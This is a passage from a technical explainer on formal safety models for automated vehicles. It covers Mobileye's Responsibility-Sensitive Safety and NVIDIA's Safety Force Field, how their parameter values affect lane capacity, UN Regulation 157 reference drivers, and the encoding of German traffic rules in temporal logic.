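The extra term $\mu$ allows for small sideways movements. No moving car keeps its sideways speed at exactly zero, because drivers and steering systems constantly make small corrections. RSS therefore counts a car's sideways speed as zero if the car returns to its current sideways position before straying from it by $\mu/2$. Since this depends on what the car does next, a planner can apply the rule exactly to its own intended path but has to estimate the result for other cars.

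Suppose the ego vehicle holds its lane while a car on its right drifts towards it at 0.5 m/s. Suppose also a response time of 1 second, sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 m/s², sideways braking of at least 0.8 m/s² and a margin of 10 centimetres. The drifting car could come 0.91 metres closer before it stopped moving sideways, and the ego vehicle could move 0.125 metres towards it. With the margin, the safe distance is about 1.13 metres. If neither car were drifting, 35 centimetres would be enough.

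### Which distance was lost last

Two cars can collide only if they are close both along the road and across it, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. Cars travelling side by side on a motorway have no gap along the road, but they are safe as long as they keep far enough apart sideways. The lorry is directly in the ego vehicle's path, with no sideways gap, which is safe while it is far enough ahead.

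Once both distances are unsafe, the proper response depends on which became unsafe last. If the distance along the road did, the response is to brake in the ordinary sense. If the sideways distance did, the cars must stop moving sideways towards each other, and afterwards may only hold their sideways position or move apart.

The reason is that the RSS formula for a safe distance reserves enough room for the matching response to work, so a distance that was safe until a moment ago still has that room. The other distance may have been unsafe for minutes and may not leave enough room for its own response. If the car alongside drifts into the ego vehicle's lane, braking might not take the ego vehicle out of its way in time, but the drifting car can always straighten up within the sideways distance it had.

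RSS also turns "do not cut in recklessly" into arithmetic this way. If a car in the next lane, travelling at the same 25 metres per second as the ego vehicle, moves in 90 metres ahead of it, the distance along the road stays above the safe minimum of 78 metres and no danger arises. If that car later slows down and the gap shrinks below 78 metres, the distance along the road is the last to become unsafe, so the ego vehicle must brake. But if the car starts to cross only 40 metres ahead, the distance along the road is already unsafe. The situation becomes dangerous when the sideways distance also becomes unsafe, and the car cutting in must then stop moving sideways. The ego vehicle already meets this requirement because it is holding its lane.

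### When the other driver does not respond

If the driver who is cutting in continues, the last of the five rules requires the ego vehicle to take evasive action, provided it can do so legally.

To find one, the ego vehicle predicts that the other car will keep its present acceleration, except that a car that is slowing down will stop rather than reverse. If a car is drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second and reducing its drift by 0.25 m/s², it should stop drifting in two seconds, half a metre further over. If it is not reducing its drift, the ego vehicle predicts that it will keep drifting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this prediction naive, and it will be wrong if the other driver suddenly swerves. The ego vehicle can only recalculate as new observations arrive.

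It then looks for a path that avoids the predicted car for a set planning time and ends with the two no longer in a dangerous situation. The path must start within the limits that the basic proper response sets on the ego vehicle with respect to everyone else, and it may never exceed the maximum rates of acceleration and braking. An evasive manoeuvre might require much harder braking than usual, up to 8 m/s², whereas the basic duty behind the lorry was to brake at 4 m/s² or more.

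The definition does not protect a tailgater, who, unlike a careful driver, has not left room for the ego vehicle to brake that hard. If the van is too close, braking at 8 m/s² counts as legal even if the van then hits the ego vehicle, since the van would be responsible for that collision. "Without causing another one" therefore means without causing another accident in the RSS sense of cause, and a car that obeys the rule could avoid one crash and end up in another.

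Evasive action has also been the hardest of the rules to turn into software. Intel, the chip company that bought Mobileye in 2017, publishes an open-source RSS program. According to Intel's *ad-rss-lib Realization*, the program does not yet include evasive manoeuvres, so it does not require a car with priority at a junction to brake for one that breaks the rules. A developer who installed only this program would lack the safeguard that Shashua relied on when he answered the charge that RSS protects manufacturers more than people. *Safe Swerve Maneuvers for Autonomous Driving* partly fills this gap by working out the distances a car needs to swerve around a braking vehicle instead of braking behind it.

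### Where routes cross

A junction has no single lane along which to measure. Suppose the ego vehicle is on a main road and another car is approaching on a side road with a stop sign. Relative to the main road, the other car is moving sideways very fast towards the ego vehicle's path. The ordinary sideways rule would therefore make the ego vehicle slow down for every car that approached a stop sign.

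RSS therefore gives each car its own route and decides which route has priority. Two cars on crossing routes are at a safe distance along the road if any of these conditions holds:

- The car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route, even if it accelerates for the response time and then brakes gently.
- One car is ahead of the other, and the car behind can stop in time if the one ahead brakes hard.
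- The two cars cannot reach the same place at the same time, whatever they do within their limits.

With the numbers used earlier, a car approaching the stop sign at 10 metres per second needs $10 + 1 + 12^2/8 = 29$ metres to stop. While that car is more than 29 metres from the sign, the ego vehicle can drive on normally.

If the situation becomes dangerous, the proper response depends on which condition kept the cars safe just before. If the side-road car was able to stop, it must now do so, and the ego vehicle may carry on. If one car was ahead, the car behind must brake. If only their timing kept them apart, both must brake. The second condition also lets a car without priority pull out in dense traffic, provided the driver on the main road has room to slow down. Without this condition, the ego vehicle might never get out of a side road at rush hour.

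Priority only determines who should respond first. A car on the main road still has a duty to take evasive action if someone ignores the stop sign, which is what "given, not taken" means in RSS. Traffic lights fit the same scheme, because a green light gives its route priority over routes with a red light. If the ego vehicle cannot tell which route another car will take, it must comply with the proper response for every possible route.

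Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply their definitions unchanged to places that have clear routes but no lanes, such as the wide roundabout around the Arc de Triomphe. A car park has neither lanes nor routes, so there they compare whole sets of possible paths. A car whose steering wheel stays still travels roughly in a circle, and limits on how quickly it can turn and change speed determine where it could go next. Two cars are a safe distance apart if they would miss each other when both brake. They are also safe if they would miss each other when one particular car brakes and the other drives on, and in that case only the first has to brake. The required braking never depends on where the other car is, so that a driver with several cars nearby does not receive conflicting instructions.

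### Pedestrians and hidden road users

RSS treats pedestrians much like slow vehicles in a car park, with their own response time, acceleration and braking. A person standing on a residential street could set off in any direction, so the model includes a straight route each way. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the person moves 25 centimetres while speeding up to 1 metre per second, and another 25 centimetres while stopping. The ego vehicle must therefore be able to stay out of a circle of radius 50 centimetres around them.

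For a pedestrian running at 10 kilometres an hour, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the same parameters and give a distance of about 15 metres, but their own formula gives about 5. The difference has legal consequences, because a car that crosses the runner's path beyond this distance is not responsible if the runner fails to stop and collides with it. Both figures depend on the runner noticing the car and starting to slow down within half a second, which may be a reasonable assumption for an adult jogger but is a poor one for a child chasing a ball.

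Pedestrians have priority on such a street. Vehicles have priority on a faster road with a pavement, where drivers may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. At a signalled crossing, priority changes with the lights.

All these rules assume that the ego vehicle can see whoever it might hit. The visibility rule covers cases where it can't. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that "but I couldn't see him" is often true but often a bad excuse. Still, a driver who assumed the worst about every hidden spot could never pull out of a side road beside a tall building, since a car might always be approaching behind it at very high speed. RSS therefore requires the ego vehicle to assume that any hidden place may contain a road user moving at any speed, unless that would make the situation unreasonable.

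One kind of unreasonable situation involves excessive speed. Suppose the ego vehicle can reasonably assume that nobody on the hidden main road exceeds 15 metres per second. A car at that speed needs $15 + 1 + 17^2/8$, or about 52 metres, to stop. The ego vehicle can edge forward until it sees 52 metres of empty road and then pull out, even if it is hardly moving at first. The limit is higher for routes with priority.

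The assumption that nobody will dash out from behind a parked vehicle sets the same kind of limit on sideways speed. The hidden person also has a duty to come out slowly enough to be seen, because RSS forbids road users to create the unreasonable situations that others are allowed to ignore.

The other kind arises when someone else must already have broken the rules, as in the earlier case of the stationary car hidden by the car in front. Once a hidden object comes into view, the assumptions about it lapse and the ordinary proper response applies, including evasive action if there is room.

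### NVIDIA's single principle

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the chip company NVIDIA's similar system, which is based on one principle instead of five rules. Every road user has a safety procedure, usually to brake firmly to a stop while holding a steady course. They must carry it out, or do something at least as safe, before it is too late to avoid a collision.

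They define "too late" by working out the space a vehicle could occupy at each future moment if it carried out its safety procedure, braking anywhere between the required rate and the maximum. They call this region of space and time the vehicle's claimed set. Drivers may do as they please until two claimed sets are about to overlap. For the ego vehicle and the lorry at 25 metres per second, with required braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², that happens when the gap falls to 39 metres.

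This is half the RSS distance because the basic Safety Force Field leaves out reaction time. NVIDIA prefers to judge all vehicles by when they start to brake, and lets each manufacturer add a margin for its own system's delay. The manufacturer of a car that takes a second to react, and might speed up during that second, would have to add the other 39 metres.

The mathematics assigns each driver a share of the danger. A function called the safety potential, written here as $\Phi$, is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ stand for the positions and motions of the two vehicles, the chain rule of calculus splits the change in danger into two parts:

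$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_A}\cdot\frac{dx_A}{dt} + \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x_B}\cdot\frac{dx_B}{dt}.$$

Each driver controls only one part of the total. Carrying out the safety procedure never makes a vehicle's claimed set grow, so it never makes that driver's part positive. If both drivers do at least as well as the procedure, the total cannot rise and the vehicles cannot collide. The duties that RSS states separately then follow from the calculation. If the lorry braked, its claimed set would move back towards the ego vehicle and the overlap would increase, so only the ego vehicle has a duty to brake.

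The two models differ over a car that cuts in too closely. In RSS, the car that cuts in must stop moving sideways, and the ego vehicle has to take evasive action only if the other car fails to do so. The Safety Force Field usually requires both cars to act at once, the ego vehicle by braking and the other car by steering back. But it never obliges anyone to swerve. A car may use a better manoeuvre than the safety procedure, but the procedure is always enough. Nistér and colleagues consider it dangerous to rely on other escape manoeuvres, because nobody can guarantee that they will work or that they will not endanger a third vehicle.

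NVIDIA also checks motion along and across the road together. Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, explains that this takes more computing power than separate checks, but that many ordinary manoeuvres are safe even when neither direction is clear on its own. When merging into a traffic jam, for example, drivers push in diagonally, getting partly in front of another car before there is a full gap. With the parameters used above, the RSS formula requires about 3 metres between two cars moving at 1 metre per second, which is probably more than most drivers would leave for a merging car.

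Pedestrians can have their own safety procedure, which may be loose enough to allow running in any direction at full speed. The ego vehicle then assumes only a limit on how fast a person can move, so the procedure covers even a child who has not noticed the car. The drawback is that the vehicle must drive very cautiously wherever people are close to the road.

Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) calls NVIDIA's Safety Force Field a "close replica" of RSS and matches terms between the two, with "safety procedure" for proper response and "critical moment" for the instant when danger begins. It also says that NVIDIA never properly specified the safety procedure, so nobody could assess the model. Mobileye was a competitor with patents to defend, but the two models do resemble each other, especially for one vehicle following another. The criticism about the missing procedure is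 now somewhat weaker, because NVIDIA's software documentation, *Safety Force Field Interface*, lists three: stop with the steering held where it is, stop in a straight line, or line up with the road and stop.

The claim that NVIDIA copied all five rules is harder to sustain, because the Safety Force Field leaves right of way out of its basic calculation. If a cyclist fails to give way, the ego vehicle must brake whatever the signs and lights indicate, so the software can make that decision without reading them correctly. A separate layer decides who should yield, and Nistér and colleagues define yielding as driving so that the other person never has to react. This separation makes the emergency layer simpler to check, but a driver who stops in a junction and blocks it still complies fully with the Safety Force Field. A court could not hold that driver responsible for what follows without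 the right-of-way rules that RSS builds in.

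## Choosing the numbers in the rules

RSS fixes the form of the safe-distance formula but leaves four numbers open: the response time, the limit on acceleration during that time, and the braking limits for the rear and front vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, because assuming harder braking by the lorry makes the rule more reliable but keeps the ego vehicle further back. The right balance depends on how much collision risk people will accept in return for roads that carry more traffic, which mathematics cannot determine.

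### What each number costs

In the earlier example at 25 metres per second, the safe gap was 78 metres, with a response time of 1 second, rear braking of at least 4 m/s² and front braking of at most 8 m/s². Suppose a manufacturer can show that its car responds in half a second and always brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The car then covers 12.75 metres before it brakes and $26^2/12 = 56.3$ metres while braking. The lorry in front still stops in 39.1 metres, so the safe gap falls to 30 metres. If the rule had to cover a lorry that could stop instantly, the 39.1 metres would no longer be subtracted, and the car in the earlier example would need a gap equal to its full stopping distance of 117 metres.

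The gap limits how many vehicles a lane can carry. If vehicles of length $L$ travel at speed $v$ with a gap $d$ between them, one passes a fixed point every $(d + L)/v$ seconds, so the hourly flow is

$$q = \frac{3600\,v}{d + L}.$$

For a lane of cars 5 metres long, all at 25 metres per second and all keeping exactly the safe gap, the results are:

| Assumptions | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
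| Original numbers | 78 m | 1,080 |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 58 m | 1,420 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 48 m | 1,710 |
| Response time of 0.5 s and rear braking of 6 m/s² | 30 m | 2,570 |
| Front car may brake at up to 12 m/s² | 91 m | 940 |
| No limit on front braking | 117 m | 740 |

American traffic engineers often quote a capacity of about 2,400 vehicles per hour for a motorway lane, reached at close to this speed. A lane would carry less than half that many with the original numbers, and slightly more than that with the quicker car. In *Vision Zero*, Mobileye presents RSS as a way to prevent crashes without slowing traffic, unlike cutting the speed limit from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour, which makes a journey take 66 per cent longer. Whether RSS can do this depends on which row of the table a regulator chooses.

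Some of the numbers affect the required following distance much more than others. Raising the rear car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 5 m/s² shortens the distance by 18 metres, while raising the front car's assumed maximum braking from 8 to 9 m/s² adds only about 4 metres. A manufacturer therefore has much more to gain from improving its own car's brakes and reactions than from making optimistic assumptions about other cars.

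A wrong assumption can still cause a crash. Suppose the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule allowed for 8. It stops in 31.25 metres, almost 8 metres sooner than expected. An ego vehicle that kept the full 78 metres, accelerated during its response time and then braked at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 7.9 metres per second, or 28 kilometres an hour. Either braking at 4.4 m/s² or holding a steady speed during the response time would have prevented the collision. The quicker car would hit harder, at 9.7 metres per second, if it followed at 30 metres and did only the minimum. It would have to brake at 7 m/s² instead of 6 to avoid the collision.

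This limit also determines who is to blame. If a front driver brakes at 10 m/s² and is hit by a rear driver who had kept a distance of 78 metres, the front driver would be responsible under a limit of 8 m/s², but the rear driver would be under a limit of 12 m/s².

### Where the suggested values come from

Most of the values in the original example match those in Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its open-source RSS program. Intel calls them suggestions that are open to discussion and regulation. The braking figures of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a rule of thumb used in German driving schools. Modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and Intel doubts whether forbidding drivers to use their full braking power is possible or tolerable. It still keeps the limit of 8 m/s², because a wide difference between the two braking figures would make the car too defensive for dense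 traffic.

Intel suggests a response time of 1 second for the ego vehicle and 2 seconds for every other vehicle, since the program cannot always detect whether a person is driving the other car. Intel also allows for acceleration of 3.5 m/s² during the response time, more than the 2 m/s² in the example. With these values, a human driver following the ego vehicle at 25 m/s would need a gap of 146 metres, or nearly six seconds of travel. Hardly anyone leaves that much room on a busy motorway, so the ego vehicle could not count on the driver behind to obey the rule.

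The assumed acceleration also lengthens the safe gap in town. At 50 kilometres an hour, with a response time of 2 seconds, allowing for acceleration of about 4 m/s² doubles the gap from 40 to 80 metres. German drivers customarily leave 25 metres. Intel suggests assuming that nobody accelerates beyond the speed limit, which would shorten the gap for a car already travelling at the limit.

Intel based its limits on sideways movement on the width of the lane. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3-metre lane has half a metre to spare on each side. If the rule required more than that, two cars could not pass in adjacent lanes without one having to respond. To fit within that space, equal limits on sideways acceleration and braking would have to be below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would then take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore chose 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking. With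 a response time of 2 seconds, a car moves 0.4 metres while accelerating and 0.1 metres while braking, which uses the half-metre available. Intel chose these numbers to make the rule usable, but cars can move sideways much faster, so the numbers cover what other drivers might do only if those drivers behave gently.

There may be no single right set of numbers even on a dry road. NIST, the American standards agency, has published slides on RSS that describe unwritten rules such as keeping a safe distance as "flexible, culturally dependent". Weather and road surface make the choice harder, and *VLM-CASE* (2026) concludes that no single set of values suits all conditions.

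### Fitting the numbers to real driving

Researchers have tried to replace rules of thumb with measurements. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) simulated 200 cut-ins from recordings of everyday driving in Shanghai to calibrate and evaluate RSS. In each one, the two cars came within 3 seconds of colliding, assuming neither changed speed. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fits the numbers to both safe driving and dangerous moments in Los Angeles, so it does not depend on a large stock of near-crashes. The right values may also vary with the type of driving. *Evaluation of false alarm alarms in truck FCW*, a study of collision warnings for lorries, sorts 450 evasive manoeuvres into three groups by driving characteristics before calibrating RSS.

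Other studies measure how RSS affects traffic and try to make it less restrictive. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) extracted 6,146 motorway car-following episodes from the Shanghai recordings, including 223 near-crashes. They replayed these with two automated speed controllers, each using either the original RSS distance or a modified one. The modified formula replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and adds a gap for stationary cars. Cars using the modified formula drove faster on average and closer together than cars using the original.

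RSS made at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes less severe than they had been with human drivers. In most of them, the modified formula raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds with one controller and from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds with the other. These results suggest that the original formula requires more room than necessary in ordinary car-following. They come from only 223 near-crashes in one city, so they cannot show how often the shorter gap would fail in rarer emergencies.

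Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) earlier tried a similar change in simulations of a leading car that brakes suddenly. Their controller calculated the safe distance from the following car's planned motion instead of assuming that it might accelerate as hard as possible. The controller was about as safe as the original in most of the risky scenarios and followed more efficiently. In the motorway example, ruling out acceleration would cut the gap from 78 to 64 metres.

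Intel considered this idea for its program but rejected it for two reasons. First, a car can speed up when it isn't meant to, for example on a downhill road, and RSS would have to account for every such case. Second, if a regulator adopted the formula as law, the car would have to keep the legal distance whether or not it was set to accelerate. A manufacturer could answer the first objection by showing that its car reliably holds its speed. The second depends on how the regulator writes the rule.

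*SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting where other vehicles will go, estimates the limits on acceleration and braking from each vehicle's recent movements. This adapts the numbers to the traffic and makes them less conservative. But a car that has braked gently for the last few seconds may still be able to brake at 10 m/s², and the safe distance is meant to cover that case. *SafeCast* also allows a metre for small sideways movements on motorways, ten times Intel's margin, so even researchers using the same formula can disagree widely about its values.

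Measurements can show how a number affects traffic, but someone still has to choose it. *SEIDM* (2026), a car-following model that does not use RSS, makes this choice unusually visible by putting it in one risk parameter. As the parameter rises, traffic flow increases from 925 to 1,244 vehicles an hour, and emergency braking time falls from 31.6 to 16.7 seconds because the car brakes more abruptly. *SEIDM* uses 0.6, from the middle of a range it calls balanced.

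### Standards and reference drivers

Writing the numbers into law is only one way to regulate an automated car. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, lists four. The regulator can set an overall accident target and leave the manufacturer to prove that the car meets it, score the car on a fixed set of traffic scenarios, state which situations the car must handle without a collision, or prescribe how the car must drive. A legally required RSS distance would be an example of the last approach. Mattas and colleagues think this approach has the greatest risk of making driving worse, because an arbitrary number could rule out better designs and disrupt traffic.

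Standards and laws have so far mostly avoided prescribing numbers for RSS. Hasuo's *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* names IEEE 2846 as the standard connected with RSS. Published by an international engineering body in 2022, it lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake, but does not set their values. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers.

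Such a phrase covers more than avoiding collisions. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) argues that current tests concentrate on collisions and fail to assess good driving as a whole. It proposes a framework for judging both single scenarios and a car's overall behaviour, which regulators could keep using once the car is on the road. But a car cannot calculate a braking distance from the word "careful", so the rules still need numbers.

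The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 uses an accident rate per hour of driving as an overall target, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). The paper warns that it is difficult to prove that any particular system meets such a target. Counting test miles has the same problem.

UN Regulation 157 goes furthest in supplying numbers. It covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person remains ready to take over, at first up to 60 kilometres an hour and later up to 130. It requires the car to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver could. For a slower vehicle that cuts in, after being visibly on the move sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, the regulation says that the car must avoid a collision if

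$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35,$$

where TTC is the time to collision in seconds and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second cuts in ahead of an automated car travelling at 25. Under the UN formula, the time to collision must exceed 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of about 12 metres at a closing speed of 10 metres per second. With the original numbers, the safe gap under RSS is 103 metres, because RSS allows for the other car braking to a stop, while the UN formula is based on that car continuing to move. If the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead, it has the first duty to respond under RSS, whereas under the UN formula the automated car must avoid the collision in any case.

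The regulation also contains two computer models of a competent and careful driver, which help to decide whether a human could have prevented a collision. One, from the Japanese car industry, starts to react when a neighbouring car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. After 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to move to the brake, it brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. Mattas and colleagues developed the other, the Fuzzy Safety Model. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a situation can be partly dangerous, to brake gently at first and harder as the danger grows, up to 6 m/s². They argue that a careful driver acts early and that the Japanese model leaves this out.

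*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each case, another car had cut in sharply and the driver had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the driver's braking and let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

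The Japanese model reacted in 34 cases and braked later than the human driver in 27 of them. It crashed in three, all with a car that moved across quickly, because the model's delay is the same however fast the other car moves across. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, and more than 2 seconds earlier in five. In one case, it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

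The comparison slightly favours the human drivers, because the researchers chose cases in which the drivers had not crashed. This probably matters little, since only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The drivers were younger than average and, in the researchers' view, no more careful than most. A model that does worse than these drivers is a poor standard of care, and a dangerous automated car could pass a test based on it. A model that brakes at every small movement in the next lane is too strict, since a test based on it could class a crash as preventable when no human would have prevented it.

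The choice of reference driver can change the verdict on a crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a simulated attacker to cause collisions that an automated car should have avoided, and then replayed each one with three reference drivers. In city traffic, the Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 88.7 per cent of the collisions, the Japanese model 79.7 per cent and a driver following RSS 97.1 per cent. In 73.8 per cent of cases all three would have avoided the collision, and in 2.2 per cent none would have. In the remaining 24 per cent, whether the automated car was at fault depended on which model was used. Since the attacker was trained to cause avoidable collisions, these figures do not show how often the models' verdicts would differ on ordinary crashes.

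In 2022, when the UN and national governments were already developing rules for more complex kinds of automated driving, Mattas and colleagues warned that performance requirements become harder to set as the driving becomes more complex. Xiao and colleagues' results support this. The Fuzzy Safety Model would have avoided 76.4 per cent of the collisions Xiao and colleagues generated on Chinese motorways but only 57.5 per cent of those at German roundabouts, where vehicles approach on curved paths and braking alone is less likely to prevent a crash.

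## Writing traffic law in temporal logic

A car that keeps every RSS distance can still break the law, for example by speeding on an empty road or rolling through a stop sign when nobody is near. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff also point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022) that RSS has no legal basis, because its rules do not come from any national law. Designers who want a car to obey a country's traffic law have to turn its statutes into formulas as well. Many traffic rules are about order and timing (stop, wait, then go), so researchers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit.

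### Operators and robustness

A temporal-logic formula is true or false of a trace, which is a record of positions, speeds and other facts at successive moments. Formulas join simple statements with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if ... then" (⇒), and add operators for time:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $G\,\varphi$ | Always: φ holds now and at every later moment | The gap is always at least 78 metres |
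| $F\,\varphi$ | Eventually: φ holds now or at some later moment | The car eventually returns to its lane |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | Until: ψ becomes true at some moment, and φ holds up to then | The car waits until the light is green |
| $P\,\varphi$ | Previously: φ held one step ago | A moment ago, the other car was not cutting in |
| $O\,\varphi$ | Once: φ holds now or held at some earlier moment | The car has stopped at the line |

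Linear temporal logic (LTL) specifies the order of events but not the time between them. In LTL, "the car eventually returns to its lane" is true whether the car returns after two seconds or an hour. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, so that $F_{[0,5]}$ means "within five seconds" and $G_{[0,3]}$ means "throughout the next three seconds". Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time limits, and its simplest statements compare a measured quantity with a threshold, as in "the gap is at least 78 metres".

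These comparisons make it possible to calculate robustness, a number that tells by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. Parameshwaran and Wang explain in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that a positive value means the trace satisfies the formula. For the statement that a gap $g$ is at least 78 metres, the robustness is $g - 78$. The values for longer formulas follow from their parts:

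$$\rho(\neg\varphi) = -\rho(\varphi), \qquad \rho(\varphi \wedge \psi) = \min(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)), \qquad \rho(\varphi \vee \psi) = \max(\rho(\varphi), \rho(\psi)),$$

$$\rho(G\,\varphi) = \min_t \rho(\varphi, t), \qquad \rho(F\,\varphi) = \max_t \rho(\varphi, t).$$

The value of "φ and ψ" is the lower of the values of φ and ψ. The value of "always φ" is φ's lowest value over time, and the value of "eventually φ" is its highest. For "φ until ψ", the calculation takes each moment at which ψ might become true, finds the lower of ψ's value then and φ's lowest value before then, and keeps the highest result.

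Every recording ends, so in practice "always" means until the end of the recording. If the recording stops while the light is still red, the formula "the car waits until the light is green" is false, although the driver has done nothing wrong. Writing "always, if the light is red, the car does not cross the stop line" instead avoids this problem.

RSS can be written in the same language. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) cites earlier work that expresses the RSS safe distance in STL. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses that distance in STL to define dangerous motorway scenarios from an international standard. A designer can therefore check the same trace against both RSS and the law.

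### From statute to formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, encoded a set of German motorway rules in MTL. They explain that traffic law is usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases on little evidence. A driverless car records the traffic around it, so it can apply a more exact rule. Their procedure has four steps:

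1. Collect the legal sources for a situation. They used the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their own law), court decisions and advice from lawyers.
2. Restate the rule precisely in ordinary language, including when it applies. Lawyers can check this version without reading any logic.
3. Define predicates, statements such as "in the same lane" that a computer can evaluate from measurements.
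4. Combine the predicates into a formula that matches the restated rule.

One paragraph of law may produce several formulas. Section 4(1) of the German regulation covers both the distance between vehicles and when a driver may brake, so Maierhofer and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each. The third step is where vague legal terms acquire numbers:

| Legal idea | Test in the motorway rules |
|---|---|
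| Braking without good reason | Braking harder than 2 m/s² with nobody ahead, or more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle ahead while the gap is safe |
| Impeding traffic | Driving at least 54 km/h below the permitted or recommended speed, with no slow vehicle ahead |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Passing slow traffic on the right at "slightly higher" speed | Less than 20 km/h faster |

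Maierhofer and colleagues call these thresholds user-defined parameters. As with RSS, someone has to justify the chosen values. A court might well decide that a driver impedes traffic long before falling 54 km/h below the limit.

### The safe-distance rule in full

Restated in ordinary language, the distance rule requires the ego vehicle to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the ego vehicle has three seconds from the start of the manoeuvre to restore it. With the predicates in words, the formula is

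$$G\Bigl(\bigl(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg O_{[0,3]}(\text{cutting in} \wedge P(\neg\,\text{cutting in}))\bigr) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\Bigr).$$

The part after $O_{[0,3]}$ identifies the start of the manoeuvre, when the other car is cutting in but was not doing so a moment before. Without the "previously" operator, a car that straddled the line for ten seconds would keep renewing the exception. A separate definition of "cutting in" requires the other car to occupy more than one lane, share a lane with the ego vehicle, and be heading towards the ego vehicle's lane from one side.

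Suppose the ego vehicle needs a gap of 78 metres, as in the earlier motorway example, ignoring small changes as speeds vary. The gap to the nearest vehicle ahead, measured once a second, is 80, 79, 77 and then 79 metres. At the third reading, a car from the next lane has just begun to cut in.

| Reading | Gap | Robustness without the exception | Did a cut-in begin in the last 3 s? | Robustness with the exception |
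|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 m | 2 | No | 2 |
| 2 | 79 m | 1 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 77 m | −1 | Yes | +∞ |
| 4 | 79 m | 1 | Yes | +∞ |
| Whole trace | | **−1** | | **1** |

Without the exception, the third reading decides the result, and the car violates the rule by 1 metre. Adding the exception makes the car satisfy the rule with 1 metre to spare. The infinite values appear because, by convention, a yes-or-no statement has robustness +∞ if it is true and −∞ if it is false. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so once the exception makes A false, the distance no longer matters. If the gap were still 77 metres four seconds after the cut-in began, the exception would have expired and the car would violate the rule.

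Three seconds should usually be long enough. If a car travelling at 25 metres per second cuts in 40 metres ahead of an ego vehicle at the same speed, and the ego vehicle waits a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², it has a safe gap again after about 2.2 seconds, even by the stricter RSS formula. This is mainly because slowing down reduces the gap it needs.

During those three seconds, however, the formula does not limit how close the ego vehicle may come to the other car. It defines when a driver breaches the distance rule, but not how a driver should respond to danger. RSS covers that response through its proper response and the duty to take evasive action. A planner that used only the legal formula would need a separate rule against collisions.

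### How many human drivers comply

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their formulas on more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording of a vehicle lasts several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.9% |
| Do not pass on the right, with exceptions | 99.2% |
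| Do not impede traffic | 99.8% |
| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

The vehicles also scored 100 per cent on the rules about stopping, turning round and leaving a lane for emergency vehicles. Those situations never arose, so the scores show only that the formulas raised no false alarms.

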